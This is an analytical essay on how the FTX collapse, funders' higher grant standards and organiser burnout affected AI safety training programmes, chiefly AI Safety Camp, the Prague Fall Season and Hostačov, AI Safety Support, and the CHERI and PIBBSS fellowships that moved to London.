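The optimism of early 2022 may still have made the Prague team more willing to start several things at once, and after November more projects were competing for the remaining funders. FTX could plausibly have affected the season in either way without ever funding it, but neither effect is enough to show that the collapse ended the season.

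### The château at Hostačov

The largest known FTX grant to a Czech project was connected to the same people. In July 2022 the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a Czech nonprofit, agreed to a grant of 107 million crowns, about $4.5 million, from the FTX Foundation to buy a château at Hostačov, southeast of Prague, and run it as an events venue. Irena Kotíková, who also led Epistea, had applied for the grant. CryptoPotato, citing Forbes, put the amount spent on the estate at about $3.5 million.

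Kotíková and her supporters wanted Hostačov to be a place where decision-makers and researchers could meet for workshops on subjects such as advanced AI, global risks and clear reasoning. It had room for about 60 people. It was not an AI safety program, and Kotíková said it was not an effective altruism project either. ESPR was the fiscal sponsor, partly because it already counted as equivalent to an American public charity. Kotíková ran a separate company that owned the building.

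The purchase became controversial in December 2022, after the bankruptcy and public criticism of another expensive property, a manor near Oxford that the British charity Effective Ventures had bought for events. The FTX Foundation doesn't appear to have disclosed the Hostačov grant before it closed, according to the Forbes report as quoted on the blog Balloon Juice. On an effective altruism forum, one critic urged ESPR to give the money back, arguing that Bankman-Fried had by then admitted to mixing customers' money with the company's own and that the movement shouldn't profit from that. The critic also thought the buyers should have announced such a large purchase without waiting for journalists to find it.

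ESPR's chairman, a friend of Kotíková's, replied that she had been planning a venue for years before the Future Fund existed and had looked at dozens of properties. Some were much cheaper but needed years of building work. Hostačov had been a hotel and was ready to use, and it cost much less than similar venues in Oxford and near Berkeley. The chairman added that nobody could expect a grantee to have discovered a fraud that professional investors had missed. Online groups hostile to the pair's work on the Czech government's response to Covid were spreading conspiracy theories about the purchase, which made both wary of discussing it in public.

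The chairman argued that a Czech nonprofit can't simply take a donation it accepted for one purpose and send it to a private company in the Bahamas, and that doing so would probably be illegal. Kotíková likewise said they knew of no lawful way to return the money and be confident that it would reach FTX's customers, and that they would wait for the courts. She had also told Czech journalists that she was prepared to repay the grant if asked.

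This was a reasonable position in the first weeks, when it was unclear who had a right to the money. The grant agreement was with the nonprofit FTX Philanthropy, later renamed the FTX Foundation, which CryptoPotato reported was not among the bankrupt companies. If ESPR had paid the wrong body, it could have faced a second demand for the same sum. The argument was weaker as a permanent position, because FTX's new managers invited recipients to return payments voluntarily in December 2022, and several charities later reached agreements with the estate. Czech law might have made such an agreement more complicated, but not impossible.

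The critic had a stronger case on disclosure. Kotíková had good reasons not to announce the purchase before it was complete, and she said she had always intended to make it public. But according to the chairman, the sale appeared in the Czech property register in mid-October. FTX failed a few weeks later, and after that, silence was bound to look like concealment, even if the original reason was innocent.

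No lawsuit, settlement or repayment over Hostačov is publicly known, and the château is still an events venue. Its operators offer groups exclusive use of 17 bedrooms and six meeting spaces (Hostačov, *A 60-bed château in Czechia where serious minds tackle important questions*). Their summer 2026 schedule includes retreats, weddings and a Czech youth program, in what they call the first full summer of the château's "next chapter" (Hostačov, *Programming from July through early September 2026*).

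It also includes a three-week residency in July, timed so that participants could attend the Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague partway through. Hostačov's *An open residency* describes it as for people who work on AI, technology and governance, many of whom are expected to come from AI safety. Nearly four years after FTX paid for the building, it was hosting a residency similar to the one Epistea had once run in Prague.

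With $4.5 million, a funder could have paid for about nine fellowships the size of PIBBSS's first. That comparison somewhat understates Hostačov's value, because a building can be used for decades and, as Kotíková pointed out, sold if the experiment fails. But a sale might not recover the purchase price. Effective Ventures later sold its manor for £10.7 million less than the £17 million it had paid, according to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*.

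### Grantees that settled or repaid

Effective Ventures was also one of the largest recipients of FTX money. Protos reports that it received more than $26 million and paid it back during the bankruptcy proceedings. It was a large organization with other donors and could keep operating after the repayment, although it later began to wind down its British operations.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned FTX money under a settlement. The Future Fund's published grants included $100,000 for BERI to hire an operations employee and $155,000 for a machine learning competition that it administered. Settling ended the uncertainty, and at least one observer thought it was the ethical and sensible choice.

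The Future Fund publicly awarded $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and an office in Berkeley. Lightcone had already spent its FTX money when the FTX estate contacted it in 2023. Everyone that Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, asked for advice told him to get a bankruptcy lawyer before replying. He spent months looking for one and ignored at least some of the estate's messages during that time. The estate sued. Habryka said that he would probably have returned the money early if Lightcone had still had it.

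AI Safety Camp's position was almost the opposite of Lightcone's. It had kept the money, so it could have offered the estate a settlement, but it had no large reserves to cover its expenses while it negotiated. If the estate had accepted half of the $255,000 in early 2023, the other $127,500 would have paid for two minimal editions and left about $11,000 for legal fees. There is no evidence that such a deal was available, and legal fees could have used up much of the gain.

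Smaller grantees could often wait for the November 2024 deadline to pass. One person, whose grant was probably too small to be worth a lawsuit, then gave all of it to charities that help people in poverty.

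## Refusals and slow decisions by the remaining funders

When a large funder closes, its grantees turn to the others. Suppose that 300 projects each want $100,000 and three funders have $8 million each. Together they can pay for 240 projects. If one funder closes, the other two can pay for only 160, and each has 150 applications to read instead of 100. The project ranked 200th loses its grant, although the project itself hasn't changed. Decisions also take longer unless the remaining funders hire more people.

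After the funding shock of November 2022, AI safety funders turned down programs including AI Safety Camp, though at least one grantmaker also doubted the quality of the camp's projects.

### Open Philanthropy's higher standard

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the exchange's failure it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. It said it would now have to choose among many more projects, including those FTX had been supporting. Its own assets had also fallen, and more people were working in these fields. Staff would still honor existing commitments and make some urgent grants, especially small ones that were clearly strong. Other applicants could submit proposals, but staff would not evaluate most of them until the pause ended.

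Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments ended around the turn of the year. By then, staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX funders, and sorted them into tiers. Under the new rule, described in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, staff would fund anything at least as good as the bottom of the fourth tier. They would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

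About 40% of grantmaking over the previous 18 months, by dollars, would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% would have met the looser one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, thought 55% was a reasonable single estimate. By that estimate, nearly half of the money had gone to work that Open Philanthropy would probably no longer fund.

The condition about time disadvantaged small programs that staff did not already know. Applicants also couldn't tell how they compared, because Open Philanthropy defined the standard by comparison with particular grants and didn't publish the ranking. Leaders of several organizations said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their tiers, but others feared that readers would mistake a ranking of grants for a ranking of organizations. Karnofsky expected to discontinue more grants than usual, but generally with enough notice for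 organizations to plan.

Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, even though its assets lost almost half their value during the year. Karnofsky expected funding for AI safety and related areas to stay flat or grow. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants because more projects were competing for that money and it wanted to keep its spending sustainable.

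### The emergency call for FTX grantees

On November 16, 2022, during the pause, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organizations that had lost FTX money (Stern, 2022, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). Grantees could apply if they had never received promised money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside. Others could apply if the collapse had hurt them in another way, such as by ending their hopes of a regrant.

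Applying was quick, as one applicant found that the form asked only for short descriptions and material already sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or by an earlier deadline in urgent cases, but warned that uncertain cases could take longer while it worked out its new standard.

Staff would take the value of continuity into account but otherwise judge applications to the call like any others. They did not promise to replace FTX's money, and they expected to reject some applications, possibly a sizeable fraction.

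One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks. The guarantee would have let grantees spend their FTX money, with Open Philanthropy paying only if the bankruptcy estate successfully demanded it back. This would have suited AI Safety Camp, which had frozen $255,000. Staff replied that they did not expect to offer a guarantee, but that grantees with this worry should still apply. Another reader warned that the estate would be more likely to sue a small grantee, and less willing to settle, if it knew someone wealthy would pay.

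Open Philanthropy invited help from donors who might give more than $250,000, and later from anyone who could give at least six figures. These donors could contribute to its effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, if the applicants agreed.

The call led to grants, but their total is unknown. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for individuals who had lost Future Fund money and needed to change their career plans. It lists grants to organizations separately, so this figure doesn't show how many programs Open Philanthropy rescued. Five months after the call, someone asked how many grants it had produced, and the discussion contains no reply.

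### Too few people to evaluate grants

Ajeya Cotra began making technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy in November 2022. She spent her first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX funding, mostly academics with their own research groups. Until October 2023, she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants. She put off open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and she thought it could easily double that amount with more staff.

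Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had a similar problem. Its head, Luke Muehlhauser, said in the organization's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, that everyone on the team was overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time. He regretted not having started to expand the team by 2021.

A third team, which had eight people by late 2023, usually handled training programs, so the shortage of technical grantmakers doesn't directly explain why a fellowship or camp failed to get money. The shortage was a bigger obstacle for people who finished such a program and wanted to start a research organization, because Cotra was especially cautious about those grants. The technical team has since grown. Open Philanthropy (2025) put the team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and expected more than $130 million in 2025.

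It is unclear how much longer applicants waited after the collapse. Open Philanthropy's pause delayed some decisions, but there are no known figures for its waiting times before and after. The LTFF's median of 29 days combines ten months before the collapse with about six months after it, so it can't show whether the fund slowed down.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The LTFF received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the field. They estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. But applications had already nearly doubled in 2022, when the Future Fund was open for most of the year, so the LTFF would have faced more competition for its money even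 if FTX had survived.

By July 3, 2023, the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its new standard. It had $992,870 in reserves, about one month's spending at that spring's rate, and expected to make only some of the delayed grants once it had raised more money.

That August, EA Funds calculated that the LTFF should spend $6.2 million over the next six months, but it expected only $2.1 million, including Open Philanthropy's matching money. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had evaluated a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, far more than the LTFF could afford. Many of the stronger applications came from participants in a larger fellowship who wanted to continue their research.

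A volunteer organizer suggested that EA Funds offer good projects 30% of what they asked for instead of rejecting them. EA Funds replied that it already adjusted budgets, but worried about leaving grantees with too little money and making them feel unable to refuse the offer. The person who closed AI Safety Support, another field-building organization, said their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it.

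The shortage eased fairly quickly. By September 13, the LTFF had received about $3.3 million in donations and matching money. Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, no longer considered it very short of money for the six months its fundraising was meant to cover, though it could still make good use of more. About four months later, AI Safety Camp announced that it might have to close.

### How AI Safety Camp ran out of money

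In early 2023, Open Philanthropy turned down the camp's brief request to replace its frozen FTX money. The organizers knew of at least one other field-building organization that got the same answer. Open Philanthropy is not known to have explained either decision publicly.

The organizers had not otherwise applied to Open Philanthropy because they thought, from their own reading of the criteria, that its grant programs did not fit. Those programs supported individuals early in their careers, university courses, and projects that selected especially promising young people. The camp had no university backing and deliberately accepted people whom more selective programs would reject. Open Philanthropy was, however, encouraging applicants not to underestimate their chances.

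Remmelt Ellen, one of the two organizers, suspected that he had not helped their case by publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build advanced AI. He had also heard that another field-building organization had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get a grant. He and Linda Linsefors, the other organizer, were unwilling to do that. The story was secondhand and Ellen named nobody, so it is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy made decisions.

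The camp's other two likely funders were the LTFF and the SFF, but the same person had evaluated it for both. He told the organizers that he was too busy to look at it again and guessed that he would not be very interested in most of the new projects. The SFF uses several evaluators, so his opinion did not necessarily decide the outcome there, but the two funders were less independent in this case than they appeared.

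In January 2024 the organizers warned that the ninth edition might be the last. It had just started, with 26 projects and 130 participants besides the project leaders. The organizers could not afford to work unpaid again, and they thought the program would probably not restart once they had moved on to other work.

A public appeal the month before had brought in little. One private donor gave €5,000. Five others offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund, but they would get their money back unless the camp raised at least $28,000 there, about half the $58,000 the organizers had earlier budgeted for a minimal edition. The $28,000 would have paid two organizers for two months to help project leaders get started, and the teams would then have finished on their own.

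### The doubts about the camp

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the LTFF, gave the clearest explanation from a funder. He reviewed the projects and project leaders proposed for an online edition, which he thought was the 2023 one. Few of them excited him, and he thought the leaders were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps.

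Project leaders had also become more important to the camp. In one earlier edition, established mentors had proposed the projects. Now anyone could apply to lead one, and the leaders chose their own teams. This let the camp take many more people without competing for senior researchers' time, but it also meant that a good record under the old system was weaker evidence that the new one would work.

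One reader of the January appeal thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. The reader noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. Of those two, one appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop, which seemed a poor return given that the previous edition had 52 participants. The reader also argued that the camp probably didn't attract the strongest applicants because MATS was now more prestigious.

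The same critic questioned Ellen's judgment of research. Ellen had shared essays arguing that nobody can keep sufficiently advanced AI safe. The critic considered these essays crank work, and some of the camp's projects dealt with related ideas. A former participant noted that three of the four projects in Ellen's part of the camp involved communication or political advocacy, and worried that doing this badly could make people in AI safety seem careless. The participant still thought the camp was probably good overall.

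### The organizers' replies

Linsefors replied that she and Ellen chose their projects separately. Ellen wanted to stop the development of AI that he believed nobody could control. Linsefors, who was responsible for most of the projects, thought advanced AI could probably be made safe. She accepted a wide range of ideas if the leader had a reasonable plan and could explain how it might reduce the danger from AI, and if the risk of harm was not too great.

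Accepting many kinds of projects addressed the worry that Ellen's views dominated the camp. It addressed Habryka's criticism less well, because it can also mean accepting many weak projects. Linsefors said that with more money and staff, the organizers could have helped project leaders improve their plans.

Ellen admitted he should not have shared some of the essays while they were so unpolished. He defended the argument and pointed out that the SFF had given their author $170,000. He also said he had set careful limits on the advocacy projects. For example, one was to assess possible messages to the US Congress without running a campaign.

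The organizers replied to the criticism about publications that the camp mainly existed to let newcomers try research. Ellen pointed to about 50 pieces of research from past camps, including forum posts, and Linsefors noted that many participants had later published elsewhere. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant, observed that the fundraising page listed only eight papers. Eight papers over about five years are too few for the drop after 2021 to show much. The number of papers is also a poor measure of a beginners' program, though it would be more worrying if participants in the later camps also produced little after leaving.

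Several people credited the camp with their careers. Bushnaq, who had given the €5,000, thought there was a good chance he would never have become an AI safety researcher without it. He worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization where six people, including both co-founders, had attended the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in 2021–22, thought its projects were weaker than those at MATS but that it was cheap enough to be worth continuing.

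These accounts are good evidence that the camp helped some people substantially. But they come from people who stayed in the field, and the best-known cases predate the editions that Habryka doubted. Bushnaq didn't think the ninth edition's projects looked worse on average than those from his own year, but he had only looked at them briefly. One participant in a recent edition regretted joining because other activities would have taught them more.

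### Arb Research's evaluation

The organizers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to study what the camp had achieved. Arb gathered information on former participants' later jobs, grants and publications, and planned surveys and interviews for a fuller second report. The lead evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection to the camp, but another member of Arb had attended early editions, and the organizers had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful former participants. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the results with some caution.

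Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher it produced. The estimate assumes a yearly cost of $60,000 to $300,000 and 100 participants a year, of whom 5% to 10% become researchers.

| Yearly cost | New researchers per 100 participants | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10 | $30,000 |
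| $300,000 | 5 | $60,000 |

The published range leaves out the highest and lowest results, which differ by a factor of ten. The costs come from the organizers' proposed budgets for future camps, not from what they had spent on past ones.

The calculation counts everyone from the camp who became a researcher, including those who would have done so anyway. If half of them would have, the cost per additional researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000, which might still be a good price. The calculation also weights all researchers equally, but the critic of the January appeal argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research.

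Habryka objected that Arb seemed to be judging future camps by past results, even though he thought the project leaders had become worse. If fewer of the later participants became researchers, the estimate would be too low. But gaps in Arb's data made the camp look less successful. For example, its records at first left out a follow-up grant of about $125,000 from the LTFF to Bushnaq's team.

### Shortage or judgment

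Open Philanthropy's refusal in early 2023 fits either explanation. It had just raised its funding standard so much that nearly half of its recent grantmaking might not have met it, and it gave no public reason for rejecting the camp. In 2022, when money was plentiful, the FTX Future Fund had awarded the same camp a $290,000 grant. Open Philanthropy's private ranking included some FTX grants, so if the camp's grant was among them, staff may know whether it would have met the old standard.

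Habryka's refusal was more clearly about quality. He objected to the projects rather than the price, and he had supported the LTFF's past grants to the camp. A richer fund might still have taken a chance on the camp, but nothing in his explanation suggests he would have.

By January 2024 a shortage of money was also a less convincing explanation. The LTFF's worst shortage had passed, and the missing $21,000 was only about 2% of what the fund aimed to give away each month, so a funder that strongly wanted the camp to continue could have found the money. But the organizers had spent little time explaining their work to funders, and one of the few evaluators who knew the camp was too busy to look at it again. A lack of attention may have mattered as well as doubts about the projects.

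The most likely explanation is that the loss of FTX money created the camp's emergency, the higher standard made a rescue less likely, and doubts about the newer projects gave funders a reason to spend their money elsewhere. The camp is therefore a poor example of a program that lacked funding even though everyone agreed it was good.

### Small donors keep the camp going

The organizers eventually raised just enough for a low-budget tenth edition, with help from small donors, including former participants. They had still not been paid for running the ninth. Linsefors was preparing an application to a newer Open Philanthropy program for projects that bring people into the field, although the organizers again doubted that the camp fit the criteria. The outcome is unknown.

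In December 2024 the organizers were still looking for money to pay the next month's stipends and the salaries for an eleventh edition. By then Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who publishes advice for donors, had put the camp at the top of his recommendations for programs that bring new talent into the field. It is unclear how the organizers paid for the eleventh edition, or what funding they had in 2026.

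## Organizer exhaustion and turnover

AI Safety Camp ran its ninth edition in early 2024 only because two people were willing to organize it without pay. Many small programs also depend on two or three people, who choose the participants, answer emails, reimburse expenses and write grant applications. When a grant runs out, they still have most of this work to do, but without pay. If one of them takes another job, the others take over that person's tasks just when they need more time to look for money. Once they have all moved on, anyone who wants to restart the program has to relearn how it worked and win back its mentors and donors.

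### AI Safety Camp's shrinking staff

Three people worked for the camp until June 2023, when the freeze on its FTX money stopped their pay and the operations coordinator left. The two who stayed, Linsefors and Ellen, did unpaid work on the ninth edition worth at least $56,000 at the camp's usual rates. Both were also researchers, and they said in a funding appeal that running operations had worn them out a little. They thought paying a third person would make the program easier to sustain.

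The camp's organizers had already saved time by having project leaders interview their own teammates, since reviewing applications to join teams had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp. But someone still had to judge the project leaders and help them improve their plans.

The low-budget tenth edition attracted 405 applications, 65% more than the ninth. Linsefors then stopped organizing but stayed on as an adviser, as Ellen announced in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal on Manifund. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, became the coordinator for technical projects.

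The appeal shows roughly what it costs to keep organizers. With $15,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, Ellen and Kralisch could each receive $18,000. For that, they would support 10 projects instead of running a full edition, and put off looking for new jobs in 2025 so that they could resume full editions when more money became available. For $40,000 they would run an edition with 25 projects. For $70,000 they could also hire a third organizer and take 35 projects.

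A third organizer would therefore have cost about $30,000 and let the camp keep running if one of the other two left. Suppose the camp needs at least two organizers, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance of keeping at least two is 64% if the camp starts with two and about 90% if it starts with three. The benefit would be smaller if a shortage of money made several people leave at once, as nearly happened in 2023.

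AI Safety Camp raised $45,115, enough for a full edition but not for the third organizer. The program survived the loss of its operations coordinator and the departure of the person who started it, and scheduled its eleventh edition online from January to April 2026 (AI Safety Camp, 2025). It was still raising money one edition at a time, and in early 2026 Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 for the next one.

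### Launching everything at once in Prague

The organizers of the first Prague Fall Season took on too much at the start. They decided to hold the 12-week season in May 2022 and opened it in September, which left about four months to prepare. Irena Kotíková described the experience in a 2023 talk at EAGxBerlin, an effective altruism conference. According to a listener's notes, possible funding, including from the FTX Foundation, was one of the reasons for starting.

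Kotíková said that launching Epistea, the season and Fixed Point together made the workload intense, and that one of the three was always getting too little attention. That year she was also working on the purchase of the château at Hostačov.

The season was large for a first attempt. The organizers counted about 150 visitors besides the 27 residents, and more than 70 events, or roughly five a week. At the busiest times, 55 to 60 people were in the building. The organizers added 357 people to the season's online chat. The four rationality workshops alone brought 19 staff and instructors as well as their participants. Residents also got a coaching program.

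Most of Kotíková's lessons were about ordinary administration. She advised other organizers to set up invoicing, reimbursements and policies before anyone arrives, because these tasks seem secondary but take up a lot of time later. A temporary international community also needs explicit rules about everything from cleaning to how people treat one another, because its members have no shared habits to rely on. Epistea felt lucky to have avoided serious problems, since it was not fully prepared for them. Residents had wanted more guidance on what the program expected of them.

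Kotíková's last lesson was that organizers should take care of themselves. They deal with people all day, pay attention to what everyone needs and manage tensions in the group, which she described as emotional labor. To avoid burnout, she recommended breaks, time alone, clear responsibilities and firm boundaries. She is not known to have said that she or anyone on her team burned out, so her advice shows only that she considered the work demanding enough to risk it.

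Epistea changed some of this for the second year. The Prague Fall Season had its own head of programs by 2023, while other staff looked after operations and the building. Epistea also asked each team in the new residency to finish a project or reach a milestone, which should have made expectations clearer.

Visitors to a season go home after a few intense months, but Fixed Point was open throughout 2023. In *Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point*, Epistea offered to help the building's users with catering, accommodation, event logistics and project management. Its staff also worked for PIBBSS and other outside projects, so they had little chance of a quiet period between seasons.

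The timetable was tight again. According to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023* (2023), applications closed on July 24, and applicants would hear by the beginning of August, about six weeks before the residency began. One commenter on the announcement said they had expressed interest more than a month earlier and received no confirmation. A technical fault could explain this, but so could a busy team overlooking the task.

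Kotíková gave her Berlin talk about a week before the second residency was due to start. Nobody involved is known to have blamed exhaustion for the apparent end of the season after 2023, but Epistea's earlier history shows how hard it can be to restart an organization after its staff leave. Most of the original team moved on after the pandemic halted planned workshops in 2020, and Kotíková and Kulveit did not relaunch the organization until 2022.

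### AI Safety Support waits for an answer

The clearest account of exhaustion comes from outside continental Europe. AI Safety Support, a project of an Australian charity, helped people enter the field, especially those who knew nobody in it. It offered advice, a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, had attended AI Safety Camp's third edition and helped organize the fourth before joining Linsefors there.

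The project ran out of money while it waited for the LTFF to decide on its application. Hepburn then announced an indefinite pause, adding that offers of money would not help. When someone asked whether the cause was burnout or lack of funds, Hepburn said it was both. By then, even with full funding, Hepburn did not want to still be running the project the next time it needed money.

A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had delayed its decision because the fund was short of money. If the application had fallen below the fund's normal standard, the LTFF would already have rejected it. A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had been talking to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided, which the donor took as a sign that the fund had concerns about the project. Hepburn could have corrected the misunderstanding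 if the LTFF had explained the delay.

The delay left the project without an LTFF grant and also made another donor less likely to pay. Hepburn thought the fund could have improved its communication more easily than it could have sped up its decisions. Telling applicants that it was short of money would have taken the LTFF almost no effort, though it is impossible to know whether the donor would then have paid, or whether Hepburn would have wanted to continue for long.

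One commenter believed that AI Safety Support had closed entirely for lack of funding, and pointed out that people who don't get paid tend to quit. Hepburn's own account deserves more weight, but both accounts fit a sequence in which the money ran out first and, by the time the project might have found more, its leader no longer wanted to run it. Hepburn left open the possibility that someone else would restart it, and the charity continued to support its other projects. Hepburn then started an organization called Ashgro.

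### Surveys of burnout

A 2026 survey suggests that strain is common among people doing similar work. Spencer Greenberg, whose team ran the survey, presented the results in an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45 and had less than ten years in their field.

| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
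| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
| Some burnout | 59% |
| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Few respondents seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder. Most could still work but found it hard to rest or set limits. Greenberg noted that burnout can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% probably includes both mild and serious cases.

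The burnout figure would be uncertain by about 9 to 12 percentage points even if a sample of this size were random. It was not random, and people with an interest in mental health may have been more likely to answer, as Hazell noted in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026). Respondents also included people working on animal welfare and other causes. The published results don't separate program organizers from researchers, so they can't show whether organizers are under more strain than anyone else.

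Some readers of Hazell's post doubted that the danger of AI was the main cause. One compared the results with surveys of young academics, including an international one in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Someone objected that academics face poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is relatively well funded. The first reader replied that the field may have money while many people in it move from one short position to the next. Academic contracts often last for years, but AI safety fellowships tend to last a few months, and then people have to apply again. Of 647 former participants in nine fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one.

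Those figures describe participants, but organizers on yearly grants face much the same uncertainty. They may also be responsible for other people's stipends, which adds to the pressure when a funding decision is late.

High stakes can make it harder to stop working. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a resident at an American AI safety workspace who burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. Workload did not seem to be the only cause. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in the San Francisco Bay Area discussed AI over lunch, at home and at parties. A senior program manager suggested that people who believe their work reduces the risk of human extinction always have a reason to keep working. These observations come from one summer, but they fit the survey, in which the most common complaint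 was difficulty switching off.

Turnover is also a common problem in other demanding work for a cause. In a poll of political organizers reported in The Nation's *As the World Burns, Organizers Are Burning Out*, most expected to still be in the field in six months to a year, but only 32% expected to be organizing in five years. This is evidence of high expected turnover, but it doesn't measure burnout, because people can plan to leave for other reasons, such as a better job.

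### Tiredness and money

Austin Chen of Manifund wondered whether AI Safety Camp was in a vicious cycle, with organizers leaving for lack of funding and donors holding back for lack of organizers. Linsefors replied that she was leaving mainly because she was tired of organizing and wanted to do other things. She said she usually loses interest after running the same event a few times, and then finds it very draining to continue. She still thought highly of the camp and would have been sad to see it end.

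Her explanation is good evidence that people get tired of organizing for reasons other than money. She had started the camp in 2018, and many people want a change after several years. Working unpaid on the ninth edition may have made her tire of it sooner, but she didn't say so. The operations coordinator's departure fits Chen's theory better, because it followed directly from the loss of pay.

Exhaustion at the camp also began well before FTX collapsed. Ellen said he was burned out during the third edition, held in a Spanish hotel. The organizers had to move the fourth online at short notice when the pandemic began. Both editions had very small budgets, and he considered them the two worst the camp had run. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from another funder. Ellen argued that reliable funding would let organizers plan ahead and commit fully instead of improvising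 each edition.

In Prague, by contrast, the team was strained partly because it took on so much while funding seemed plentiful. Opening later would have helped more directly than extra money, which might have paid for more staff but might equally have encouraged the organizers to start another project.

Exhaustion can be a cause in its own right, though insecure funding often makes it worse and more likely to end a program. A funded program can give a tired organizer a few months off or hire a successor before the organizer leaves. AI Safety Camp managed a handover on a small budget because Kralisch was willing to step in and Linsefors stayed on to advise. AI Safety Support had no money left to pay a successor when Hepburn wanted to stop.

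A change of leadership is weak evidence of exhaustion unless the people involved explain it. For example, CHERI's director became an adviser when the fellowship moved to London, but is not known to have cited burnout as a reason.

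## Why two summer fellowships moved to London

The CHERI and PIBBSS summer fellowships both moved to London in 2024. PIBBSS fellows had spent six weeks together in Prague in 2023, and the 2024 fellows spent three months in London. Both programs went to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, and both said they chose it largely for the people they would meet there. Neither is known to have said that a funder asked for the move.

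### The office

LISA opened in September 2023, within weeks of both programs finishing their last season on the continent. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, offered residents 24-hour desk access, meals, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and housing. Long-term residents' rates depended on their circumstances, and a limited number of short-term visitors paid nothing. Early occupants included Apollo Research, the course provider BlueDot Impact, and MATS fellows extending their projects.

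The founders argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. The British government had just hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI safety institute. Researchers and officials worked within 30 minutes of one another. Many capable people also couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family.

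These are mostly reasons to prefer London to the Bay Area. They matter less when the alternative to London is Geneva or Prague, since visas and family ties could just as easily be reasons to stay there.

### From CHERI to Pivotal

CHERI had already changed its format once. In 2022 its 21 fellows met for the first week and the last weekend and worked mostly remotely in between. In 2023 CHERI brought everyone to Geneva for the whole program.

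The 2024 fellowship covered technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Applicants submitted a preliminary research proposal, and research managers helped those accepted refine it and find a mentor. Pivotal (2024) paid fellows £5,000, about the same per week as CHERI had paid in Geneva. It also provided weekday lunches and dinners and helped with travel and housing. Anyone could apply, whereas CHERI had asked for students or recent graduates.

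The new leadership does not explain the move well, since one of the two new co-directors, Tobias Häberli, had already run the program in Geneva. Pivotal said it had changed its name because its projects were no longer confined to Switzerland.

Pivotal told a reader that it wanted fellows to spend the summer among many people working on global catastrophic risks. Switzerland's small network couldn't offer that, but London, and particularly LISA, could. Pivotal added that fellowships alone were not a good way to build a new hub, because they are seasonal and do little to keep people in a city for long.

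To see how strong the second argument is, suppose a fellowship brings 20 people to a city each summer, two of them settle there, and a quarter of those who have settled leave each year. The community stops growing at eight people, because two then leave each year, as many as arrive. A research group that hires eight people reaches the same size without years of fellowships.

Fellowships can still help a hub that has employers. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran PIBBSS, list the Prague research group on complex systems among the places their alumni went to work. Geneva had policy organizations, which CHERI valued, but fewer employers for technical AI safety researchers.

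A fellowship can train people well without creating a lasting local community. Pivotal's point about hubs therefore explains why it gave up on building one in Switzerland, but doesn't show that fellows learned less there. The small network is a more direct reason for the move because it affects what a fellow can gain from a single summer.

Pivotal was not very worried about access to mentors, because it expected most fellows to talk to them online wherever the program was. That removes one of the usual arguments for London and leaves the value of being around the other people in the building.

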